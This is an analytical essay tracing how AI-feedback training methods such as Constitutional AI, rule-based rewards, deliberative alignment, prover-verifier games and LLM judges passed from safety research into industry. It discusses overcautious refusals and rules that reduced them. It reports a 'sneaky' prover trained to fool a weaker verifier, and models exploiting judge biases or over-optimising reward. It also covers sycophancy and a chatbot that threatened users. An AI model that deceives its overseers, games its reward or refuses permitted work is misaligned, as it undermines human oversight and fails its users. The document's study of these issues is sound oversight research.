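Rubrics, LLM judges and automatic checks now supply much of the reward in commercial training. Safety researchers proposed several of these methods years before companies used them, but the companies could have developed them independently. Any team with a capable model and a large labelling bill might think of using the model to produce the labels.

Four questions help to trace where a method came from:

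- Do its developers cite alignment research?
- Did the same people work on the research and the product?
- Is the technique the same in its details?
- Would somebody have come up with it anyway?

Citations are the easiest evidence of a method's origin to check, but engineers sometimes cite a famous paper for a method that only resembles it, and companies that keep their training secret cite nothing. Shared staff are better evidence because people bring know-how that never gets into papers. A match in technique counts for more when the detail is unusual, such as drawing a written principle at random for each comparison, than when it is a fairly obvious idea like asking a model which of two answers is better.

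### Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude is the simplest case because Anthropic invented Constitutional AI and has named it as part of Claude's training since 2023. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, written mainly by Amanda Askell, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The original 16 short principles have become a long essay that explains the reasons for its values. Anthropic says that Claude uses the essay to write training conversations and rank possible answers, and that this practice grew out of Constitutional AI. Anthropic also uses human feedback, and does not disclose how much each source contributes.

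Claude therefore passes the first three tests, but mostly because a company founded by safety researchers is using its own research, so other companies are better evidence about the industry.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes "rule-based reward models". A copy of GPT-4 reads a user's request, the response and a rubric written by people, then classifies the response as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or a reply with forbidden content. Training rewards refusals in the desired style when the request is harmful and answers when it is harmless.

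Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published a more detailed version in 2024. They split the rules into small statements that a model can mark true or false, such as whether the reply apologises or passes judgment on the user. They use a formula to turn the marks into a number, then add it to the score from the ordinary reward model. Suppose the reward model gives a scolding refusal 2.0 and a courteous one 1.5. If the rules subtract 1 for passing judgment on the user, the scolding refusal's total falls to 1.0, below the courteous one's 1.5.

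For its rule-based models, OpenAI cited Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built in 2022. Amelia Glaese and colleagues had people judge whether Sparrow's replies broke specific rules, and trained a reward model on those judgments. Geoffrey Irving, an inventor of debate, was senior author of the Sparrow paper. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI also discuss Constitutional AI, but object that its broad principles leave too much to the model's discretion. OpenAI acknowledged the alignment work but changed the method to control refusals more tightly.

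The connection is closer for deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model that can also read the policy scores the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers fine-tune a model on the rest, leaving the policy out of the prompt so that the model learns to recall it.
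4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge scoring the answers but not seeing the reasoning.

The sequence resembles that of Constitutional AI, which also fine-tunes a model on rule-guided answers and then applies reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The main change is that the trained model learns the rules themselves and reasons about them before it answers. Glaese, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, is a co-author. The citation, the technique and at least one researcher's career all link this method to alignment research.

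OpenAI has kept revising its safety training, and in 2025 it introduced "safe-completions" with GPT-5, which it described as its latest approach to preventing disallowed content. This training rewards the model for replying as helpfully as it safely can, instead of first deciding whether to refuse. This again changes what the judge rewards, without requiring the judge to detect anything that a trained person would miss.

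### Google, the Chinese developers and an open pipeline

Google's first Gemini report, from December 2023, describes a way of producing safety data that was "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI". Google's engineers put versions of the company's content policy in the prompt as constitutions, then had a language model revise answers and choose between candidates. Those are the two main operations of Anthropic's method, so the citation acknowledges real borrowing. Google did not publish the wording of its constitutions. The Gemini 2.5 report, from 2025, describes a wider use of AI feedback, in which reinforcement learning relied on verifiable rewards and on "generative" rewards from models.

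The Chinese company DeepSeek also credits Anthropic in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3. For questions that no program could check, DeepSeek says it used "the constitutional AI approach", with DeepSeek-V3's own votes on answers as the feedback. The company reports large gains on subjective evaluations.

DeepSeek's report does refer to Anthropic's method, but the two companies' methods are only loosely similar. Anthropic used AI labels to reduce harm and kept human labels for helpfulness, while DeepSeek used AI labels for open-ended questions in general. DeepSeek's report also doesn't print a constitution, so outsiders can't tell how much written principles shaped the votes. The clear similarity is that both companies trained a model on a model's judgments.

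Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, using a "self-critique rubric reward". The model wrote several answers to an open-ended request, and a version of the same model acting as critic compared them in pairs, using a rubric. Some criteria described good answers, and others forbade tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question. Moonshot also kept training the critic on problems with verifiable answers, hoping this would improve its judgment elsewhere.

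Despite its name, this method is closer to AI preference labelling than to the self-critique in Constitutional AI, because the critic ranks answers instead of revising them. The rubric serves as a constitution, but a similar design could have come from work on LLM judges, and the method's details don't show which was the source. Moonshot's early 2026 report on Kimi K2.5 describes generative reward models that grade answers by the company's own criteria, with several alternative rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit. By then, such methods were ordinary engineering, and developers had little reason to explain where the idea came from.

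Tulu 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, is easier to trace because the institute published its data and code. Nathan Lambert, whose book on RLHF is the source of several examples above, led the project. The team collected answers from many models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They used the ratings to form pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then trained on those pairs without a separate reward model. A final training stage used verifiable rewards.

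For the ratings, the team adapted UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset for which researchers led from Tsinghua University had GPT-4 grade a large collection of answers. UltraFeedback combines the goal of RLAIF with the methods of people who were using GPT-4 to evaluate chatbots, so it can't be credited wholly to either safety research or ordinary engineering.

### Prover–verifier games and the "universal verifier"

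All these systems use AI preference labels or something close to them. In August 2025, The Information published a more ambitious claim about OpenAI, calling "universal verifiers" the company's "secret weapon". Reinforcement learning works best when researchers can quickly verify answers, and the article was about extending it to subjects where that is hard. According to accounts of the article, one model checks and grades another's answers by researching them in various sources.

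Other press reports traced this tool to prover–verifier games, which OpenAI's superalignment team had studied. The company had set up that team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If the reports were right, a leading company had used a method designed for overseeing such systems in its main training process, which would be a very strong example for optimists.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began with a side effect of verifiable rewards in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they trained a model only to answer school mathematics problems correctly, its solutions became hard for people to check quickly. They wanted "legible" solutions, meaning that a reader would accept the correct ones and not be fooled by similar-looking wrong ones.

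Their method pits a strong model, the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI put the difference between them at about three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000, in the computing power used for their initial training. The small verifier stands in for a person who could not solve the problem but might be able to follow a clear solution. Each round of training goes as follows:

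1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, some right and some wrong. It learns to give the right solution to a problem a higher score than the wrong one.
2. They instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", with equal probability.
3. A helpful prover earns its reward for a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing. A sneaky prover earns it for an incorrect solution that the verifier finds convincing.
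4. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

The reward has to satisfy two conditions. Any solution that fits the prover's role must earn more than any solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, the more convincing one must earn more. If v is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, a simple rule with both properties is

reward = 1 + v if the solution fits the role, and 0 if it doesn't

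Under this rule, a helpful prover gets 1.9 for a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.9, but only 1.3 for a correct solution so muddled that the verifier scores it at 0.3. It gets 0 for any wrong solution, even one that the verifier scores close to 1. A sneaky prover would get nearly the highest possible reward for that same wrong solution.

If the helpful prover were not rewarded for correctness, it would learn to persuade. The sneaky prover supplies well-disguised mistakes, and with too few of them the verifier might accept anything neatly written.

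The aim is completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always finds a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game has a suitable equilibrium exactly when both properties can hold. In that equilibrium, the verifier moves first, using the strategy that does best against the prover's best response, and neither gains by changing strategy. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models can't represent every such function, so the experiments could only aim for approximate versions of both properties.

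The approximations worked fairly well. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. In one of OpenAI's examples, a solution from the fifth round calculates the age of Shawna's father in steps any reader can check. It starts with Aliya's age, 3, multiplies it by three to get Shawna's age, and multiplies that by five to get her father's.

More surprisingly, legibility to a small model carried over to people. As training went on, human judges with limited time became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. According to The Decoder, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on those from the new method.

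But the legible model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", a kind of alignment tax. A company that sells correct answers therefore has a reason not to use the method, at least for customers who never read the reasoning behind them. Later researchers proposed leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form others can check, which might avoid the loss.

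The other limitation matters more for beyond-human oversight. Training both the verifier and the provers required a program to compare every solution with a known answer. Kirchner and colleagues left problems without known answers to future work.

The paper reported to be the origin of the universal verifier credits the "Superalignment Games team", so the technique did come from the superalignment effort. Three of its six authors, including Jan Leike, had left OpenAI by the time it appeared. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using formal proof tools, and some readers linked this success to the universal verifier. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* names Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown as the three people behind the result, and none of them is an author of the paper.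 This is only weak evidence against a connection, since a team of three would have relied on tools that colleagues had built.

The reported technique doesn't match prover–verifier games well either. Those games make the solution clearer so that a weak verifier can judge it, while the reported universal verifier strengthens the grader by letting it look things up. That sounds much more like an LLM judge with extra resources. Prover–verifier games do produce a robust verifier as well as a clear prover, and OpenAI may have developed that part further. But the public evidence doesn't show that it did, so the claim shouldn't count as a documented case of industry adopting beyond-human oversight.

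### Researchers who only wanted cheaper labels

People with no connection to AI safety had their own reasons to replace human labellers. In August 2021, sixteen months before Constitutional AI, Shuohang Wang and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-3 to label data for language tasks such as classification and summarisation. They found that labelling enough data to train a model to the same performance cost 50% to 96% less with GPT-3 than with humans. The tasks didn't include choosing between an assistant's replies, but the paper already made the full economic case for replacing human labellers.

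In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli, political scientists at the University of Zurich, wanted labeled text for their research on politics, so they had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles by topic, relevance and point of view. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowdworkers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the price.

AI feedback also entered production through evaluation. In early 2023, academics were building chatbots faster than they could pay people to compare them, so they used GPT-4 instead. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested this practice that June and named it "LLM-as-a-judge". GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A developer who trusts a model to decide which of two chatbots is better can easily start training on its decisions.

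AlpacaFarm, which Yann Dubois and colleagues at Stanford released in May 2023, was designed to let academics experiment with RLHF without paying for human comparisons. The team simulated a pool of annotators by giving several models different prompts, and randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels to mimic human inconsistency. With human labels, training for too long eventually made the answers worse even as the reward kept rising, and the simulation reproduced this only when its labels were noisy. The simulated labels cost around a fiftieth as much as human ones.

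These projects make it very likely that companies would have adopted AI labels without Constitutional AI. Within about two years, several groups had reached similar methods because they were cheaper or more convenient, and the price of using a model was falling. I expect written constitutions would have taken longer, because a developer who only wants cheap labels can ask a model which answer is better without writing any principles.

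However, AlpacaFarm is only partly independent of safety research, because it simulated the feedback for RLHF, which came from people trying to solve alignment. If nobody had shown that a reward model could turn preferences into a useful assistant, demand for cheap preference data would have been much lower. The case for crediting safety research therefore depends heavily on whether RLHF would have appeared without that research.

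### Would somebody else have developed RLHF?

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued about this in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Christiano had published a defence of the RLHF work done from 2017 to 2020, and Habryka replied in the comments.

According to Christiano, RLHF was always meant as a first step towards scalable oversight. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all require a model to learn from expensive judgments. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought even basic RLHF was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might later go wrong with it. The first RLHF project at OpenAI could have used feedback from a program, but Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager and now head of Anthropic, thought human feedback would be more convincing. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017,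 planning to start with RLHF and go beyond it with debate.

Both RLHF and the people who developed it came from alignment research. Safety researchers made it available sooner and in a cleaner form, but Christiano thought others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He also thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies had other makeshift ways to fix obvious faults. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, perhaps bringing powerful AI forward by a few days.

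Habryka thought this was far too low. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka valued its effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The technique did not seem inevitable to Habryka either, since a year and a half had passed between the two models and no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline. Habryka did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

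Christiano answered that the models had improved between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to use. He thought people had not noticed how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway. He named John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT, as someone else who would have done RLHF. Habryka was unimpressed because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought an RLHF team at a company that Christiano's work had not influenced would have been better evidence.

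Part of the disagreement over money was a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total investment in AI in 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. But they still disagreed about timing. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka thought it would have arrived 8 to 16 weeks later.

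A partial test came in February, when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, which threatened some users. Habryka relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next-best method did not produce a product that a company could sell. Another commenter noted that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not, and thought Microsoft had just done the training badly. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the launch doesn't settle whether the next-best method could have produced a sellable product.

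Both sides of this argument are a problem for people who cite RLHF as proof that safety research is valuable. If Christiano is right, companies would have had something similar before long, and the research deserves credit only for the head start. Habryka's view implies that the research was worth billions, but that much of that value consisted of speeding up a race that safety researchers had reason to fear.

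I find Christiano's position more plausible for AI feedback than for RLHF. Alignment researchers on the OpenAI team had discussed early on whether later models might predict people's preferences well enough to make new human data unnecessary. But the idea needed better models, which companies were going to build anyway. Once those models existed, researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and elsewhere saw the same opportunity.

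Christiano also conceded that most of the more ambitious research meant to follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and started working only on later models. He had expected debate and decomposition (splitting a problem into parts, as in amplification) to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited until larger models made the work easier, and Christiano considered this the best argument that the early effort had little impact. Because debate and amplification needed larger models, their absence from products during those years is weak evidence about whether companies would have wanted them.

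The table gives the verdict for each system, as far as public documents allow.

| System | Training signal | Cited source | Verdict | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Model ranks answers by a constitution | Constitutional AI | Direct descent within one company | Share of AI and human feedback |
| GPT-4, rule-based rewards | Model checks answers against written rules | Sparrow; later also Constitutional AI | Descent, with a changed method | Role in current models |
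| OpenAI reasoning models, deliberative alignment | Judge scores answers by safety policy | Constitutional AI, as a related method | Close descent, with a shared author | Weight beside other rewards |
| OpenAI's "universal verifier" | Model researches and grades answers, according to press reports | None public | Unproven | Almost everything |
| Gemini | Model revises and chooses answers by content policy | Constitutional AI, for the first version | Acknowledged descent | Wording of the constitutions |
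| DeepSeek-V3 | Model votes on answers | Constitutional AI | Acknowledged but loose descent | The constitution, if there was one |
| Kimi K2 | Model compares its own answers by rubric | Not established | Similar technique, uncertain descent | Weight beside other rewards |
| Tulu 3 | GPT-4o ratings, then automatic checks | UltraFeedback | Mixed descent | How OpenAI trained GPT-4o |

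## How the papers justified AI feedback

A company can use a method from safety research without sharing the researchers' reasons for developing it. Most of the papers behind AI feedback state their reasons, which range from supervising AI that outperforms people to saving money on labels.

### Four motives for Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing Constitutional AI. They wanted to study how AI could help supervise other AI, which they called scaling supervision. Their earlier assistant had learned to evade harmful requests, and they wanted one that would explain its objections. They also wanted outsiders to see what the company was training for, since nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, even if the labels are published. Finally, they wanted to change the assistant's objectives without collecting new human labels each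 time.

The last three reasons would appeal to almost any company with a chatbot. Only scaling supervision is about oversight, and Bai and colleagues justified it in two ways. They argued that it was efficient, because people could concentrate on giving a small amount of high-quality feedback. They also argued that AI systems already matched or exceeded people at some tasks and would do so at more, so developers needed ways to oversee them. Scaled supervision might be one, if the supervisor's ability grows in proportion to that of the system it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with people's goals.

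A supervisor has to keep up with the model it supervises and have the right goals, and meeting one condition doesn't help with the other. A supervisor with the right goals may miss a flaw if it falls behind, and one that keeps up but has different goals may notice the flaw and let it pass. Using the same model as worker and judge helps the judge keep up, provided that the model's judgment improves along with its work, but the judge will share any bad aims the worker has.

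Bai and colleagues found that more capable models were better at identifying harm. This is encouraging for the first condition, but only for harms that crowdworkers could also recognise. The researchers also warned that scaling supervision would automate more decisions and quite possibly make them harder to see.

### Cost, tone and superhuman feedback

Lee and colleagues at Google, who compared human and AI labels, give a much simpler reason for using AI feedback. They say in their abstract that RLHF works but good preference labels are expensive, and they offer AI feedback as a way around this limit. They credit Constitutional AI as the first work on RLAIF, but their abstract and introduction leave out its argument about systems beyond human level.

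Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) also used AI feedback in *AlpacaFarm* to save money, in their case on academic experiments. They list as a limitation their assumption that researchers have access to a model much more powerful than the ones they are training, and acknowledge that this assumption fails for anyone building a state-of-the-art model. Scalable oversight is meant for the reverse situation, in which the supervisor is weaker than the model being supervised.

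*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) starts with models that had become overcautious or judgmental because human labellers lacked precise instructions. In one experiment, some labellers preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a mistake often meant paying for new labels. On a score combining safety and usefulness, the rule-based method reached 97.1, training with human safety labels reached 91.7, and a model trained only to be helpful reached 95.8. The needless refusals caused by the human safety labels apparently outweighed the gain in safety.

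*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, opens with the most ambitious premise, that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. The researchers were concerned that human judgment would limit what models could learn, rather than that people might lose control of them. To remove this limit, they had a model grade its own answers. It wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each one three times from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the grades and trained the model to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one. Two rounds of this raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4.

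This is a real improvement, but it is not evidence of superhuman feedback. The researchers had trained the judge on sample evaluations that agreed with people's rankings, and they measured its quality by how often it agreed with such rankings. A judge better than people would score lower on that test whenever it was right and they were wrong. The model also did not improve at mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggested to Yuan and colleagues that it was mainly learning to use its existing knowledge better.

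OpenAI's two papers on critic models are more directly about human oversight. McAleese and colleagues open by saying that people's ability to evaluate outputs fundamentally limits RLHF. They distinguish scalable oversight from self-correction, in which a model critiques its own work to produce a better answer. Scalable oversight, as they define it, aims to help a human judge assess answers correctly, not to make the model more capable. Most work on AI preference labels would not meet this definition, because it removes the human judge.

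The use of AI critics assumes that faults are easier to confirm than to find. Saunders and colleagues gave an example where this might not hold. Evaluating a plan to solve climate change may require answering complicated economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

### Eight papers compared

The table compares these papers with UltraFeedback, the dataset that the Tulu 3 team adapted. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes human feedback as limited by time, labour and human ability. The third column covers abstracts and introductions unless otherwise noted. A paper counts as having tested beyond-human supervision only if its experiments included work that human judges could not reliably assess unaided.

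| Paper | First problem in the abstract | Mentions beyond-human supervision? | Tests it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | People miss flaws in summaries | Yes | No, the task was fairly easy |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Supervising more capable AI | Yes | No |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | A poorly understood process, starting with its cost | No | No |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | Limits on human time, labour and ability | Only under related work | No |
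| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | Superhuman agents need superhuman feedback | Yes, to build such agents | No |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Expensive labels | No | No |
| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | People's limited ability to judge outputs | Yes | Partly |
| Mu and colleagues, 2024 | Overcautious or judgmental models | No | No |

CriticGPT gets a "partly" because experienced contractors often missed the planted bugs, but programmers could understand them once someone had described them.

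Two 2025 papers continue the work on models that reward themselves. *RLSR* presents self-judging as a way to avoid external verification, large amounts of human-labelled data and specialised training environments. In its experiments on arithmetic puzzles and problems from an integration contest, the best versions perform almost as well as training with a formal check. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* has the judge assess each step of a mathematical argument, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly at mathematics. It attributes the wide use of LLM judges to their scalability, adaptability and low cost.

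Eight papers are too few to estimate how common any motive is. Even in a random sample, one partial test among eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 53%, and these papers were chosen because they are well known and cover different methods. The coding is also debatable, since some abstracts begin with a result rather than a problem. Companies may also have run tests they never published. The comparison does show that both motives existed from early on, and that several prominent papers invoked beyond-human supervision without testing it.

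### What a motive is evidence of

Constitutional AI and Google's RLAIF both ask a model which of two answers is better, and the accuracy of the labels doesn't depend on why each team used the method. A safety motive is therefore no reason to expect a method to work on harder tasks.

A method developed for commercial reasons can still be useful for safety. Mu and colleagues devised their true-or-false statements to get refusals with the right tone. Somebody overseeing a long piece of AI research could try the same method, but they would first have to work out which statements to check. In the 2024 paper, the company had settled the policy before applying the method.

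Motives are better evidence of what researchers chose to measure. A team that wants cheaper labels will measure cost and win rates, and has no reason to look for tasks its raters get wrong. A team worried about superhuman systems does have reason to test such tasks, so it is disappointing that the more ambitious papers lack those tests, though cost explains some of the omission. Motives also help show whether a method came from oversight research, but researchers may have written their introductions with reviewers, employers or funders in mind.

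### The charge of safetywashing

A more serious possibility is that some oversight research is ordinary capability research under another name. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. It examines whether models that did well on safety benchmarks were simply the more capable ones.

They first combined the results of 12 standard tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each model. The score gave more weight to tests that distinguished the models well. They then ranked 26 chat models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The measure, Spearman's correlation, is

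ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models whose rankings differ only in the order of the top two, the sum of d² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%.

Ren and colleagues tested two benchmarks for scalable oversight. The correlation with a combined capability score was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, which supplied the story questions in the sandwiching experiment. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, although a test usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single test. They concluded that these benchmarks measure little beyond general capability, and that many oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

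The correlations support the first conclusion much better than the second. If a company announces that its new model scores higher on QuALITY, it has shown that the model reads well, and it would be misleading to call this progress in oversight. But the sandwiching experiment used QuALITY as a source of known answers. It compared people who had the model's help with people who didn't and kept the model the same, so a more capable model could not have produced the difference.

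Ren and colleagues make the same distinction for a measure of whether models know how confident to be. They say the measure can be informative for comparing methods on one model but is highly misleading across models. They doubt that researchers would keep following a rule to hold the model fixed once a benchmark became popular, because researchers have abandoned similar rules before. That is a good argument for designing better benchmarks, but it doesn't invalidate experiments that followed the rule.

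One reader raised another objection in the comments on adamk, Ren and colleagues' *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post about the study. More capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so the correlation could partly reflect the history of the field. Researchers could also change the correlation by choosing different models. adamk agreed that the correlations were neither intrinsic nor causal, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow.

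On that view, researchers should leave problems that disappear with scale to the companies. *The Sweet Lesson* starts from the same premise and argues that safety methods ought to improve with more computing power. For example, a longer debate between two AI assistants should give people more confidence that the protocol encourages honesty. However, this refers to computing power spent on oversight, whereas Ren and colleagues measured computing power spent on training the model. More training may make a model better at debating without making it more honest.

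The study gives a reason to be wary of relying on scale. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −66.8%. A model can know more science and still be more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. GPQA measures the knowledge but not this tendency, so a high score is weak evidence that people can trust the model's answers.

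Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which work by well-known safety researchers counts as safety research by default. This could easily have happened with AI feedback, because the Anthropic and Google methods are so similar. But Ren and colleagues also blame public relations and the pursuit of grants for such labelling, and their correlations cannot show why any particular team described its work as it did.

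### Product work and the meaning of alignment

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay about OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that commercial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". It compares RLHF to the focus groups companies have long used to design and market products. According to the essay, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are sensible aims for a chatbot, but training towards them is a different problem from preventing a catastrophe. Ren and colleagues mention a related criticism, that "business alignment" reduces human values to preferences about tasks such as summarising and writing code.

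Rule-based rewards fit this description well, since they adjust how a commercial chatbot refuses requests. But giving someone in danger a hotline number that doesn't work is a safety failure, and it is worth fixing whether or not the fix also improves the product. The essay accepts that such methods may help with concrete harms. Its charge is less convincing for CriticGPT, whose developers were trying to address the limits of human judgment, although their work also led to a product.

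The essay's best point is about the wording of Claude's early principles. One had the judge choose the response that "implies that the AI system only has desires for the good of humanity". This rewards a model for appearing to have good aims, which a model with bad aims could also learn to do.

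## How models exploit the judges that train them

A judge that rewards a model for appearing to have good aims may teach it only to appear to have them. The same can happen with any quality a judge measures imperfectly, but the damage depends on how the developer uses the judge.

Bias is a systematic error in a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers. Suppose a judge gives an extra half point to every answer that opens with a summary. The error cancels out if a developer uses the judge to compare two finished models that open with summaries equally often. Exploitability is how much a model can raise its score through the judge's errors while training against it. If the extra half point is part of the reward, the model will probably learn to open every answer with a summary, even when the reader doesn't need one.

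### Biases on a fixed set of answers

A judge has position bias if its choice between two answers depends on their order in the prompt. Researchers measure this by showing it the same pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on summaries of 200 recent Guardian science articles, written by four models. The judges compared the summaries without the option of a tie. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. When a judge reverses itself, one of its two verdicts must be wrong unless the summaries are equally good, so a reversal rate of 53% means that at least a quarter of the verdicts were wrong or arbitrary.

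The judges usually favored the summary next to the article, not simply the one they read first. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck with the first position 52 times as often as with the second. When the article came last, it stuck with the second position 3.6 times as often as with the first. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better.

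Published figures also depend on how researchers read the verdict. One shortcut is to check which label the judge is most likely to produce as its first token, without letting it write anything. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied 924 pairs where the judge would not have started its response with a verdict. The shortcut produced reversals on 89.7% of them, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. It hardly changed the judge's accuracy in most tests, so it mainly distorts measurements of the bias.

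Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. In the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the time, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer summary can contain more of the article. When the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries until almost all were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%.

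A judge may also prefer its own outputs. One of the four judges, GPT-OSS-120B, had written some of the summaries, but overall it didn't favor them more than the other judges did. There is better evidence that a judge can favor models trained on its outputs, a less obvious problem that Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) identified in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of the small model Mistral 7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two trained models against each other.

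The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate from its own teacher with its average win rate from both teachers. Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Each student's average is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The measured score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when other models from the teachers' series judged instead, and to 2.8% with models from older series. Another pair of teachers, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage.

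The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time, so the teachers had evidently passed on some recognisable style. Leakage was much weaker, at 5.2%, when students learned from their teachers' preferences instead of their teachers' answers. RLAIF trains on preferences, but developers often use both kinds of data.

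### When more training makes answers worse

When a model is trained against an imperfect judge, the judge's score and the true quality of the answers usually rise together at first. Later, quality peaks and falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out the typical curve that quality follows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

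The researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human graders, because having people grade every stage of training would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the answers' true quality.

In the simplest kind of optimisation, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the distance between the original answers and the chosen ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The true score then follows

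R = d(α − βd)

where α represents the early gains and β the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce them. The formula for reinforcement learning has log d in the brackets instead of d. The table shows what happens with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, if the average answer before optimisation scores 0.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
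| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing from six. With so many candidates, the top-scoring answer is likely to be one that the reward model has badly overrated. Gao and colleagues found that using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons reduced the problem. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping the training early, and it did not improve the true score at any given distance from that model.

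AI feedback makes comparisons cheap, so a developer might hope to train much harder against a reward model built from millions of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that extra data helps surprisingly slowly. The best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

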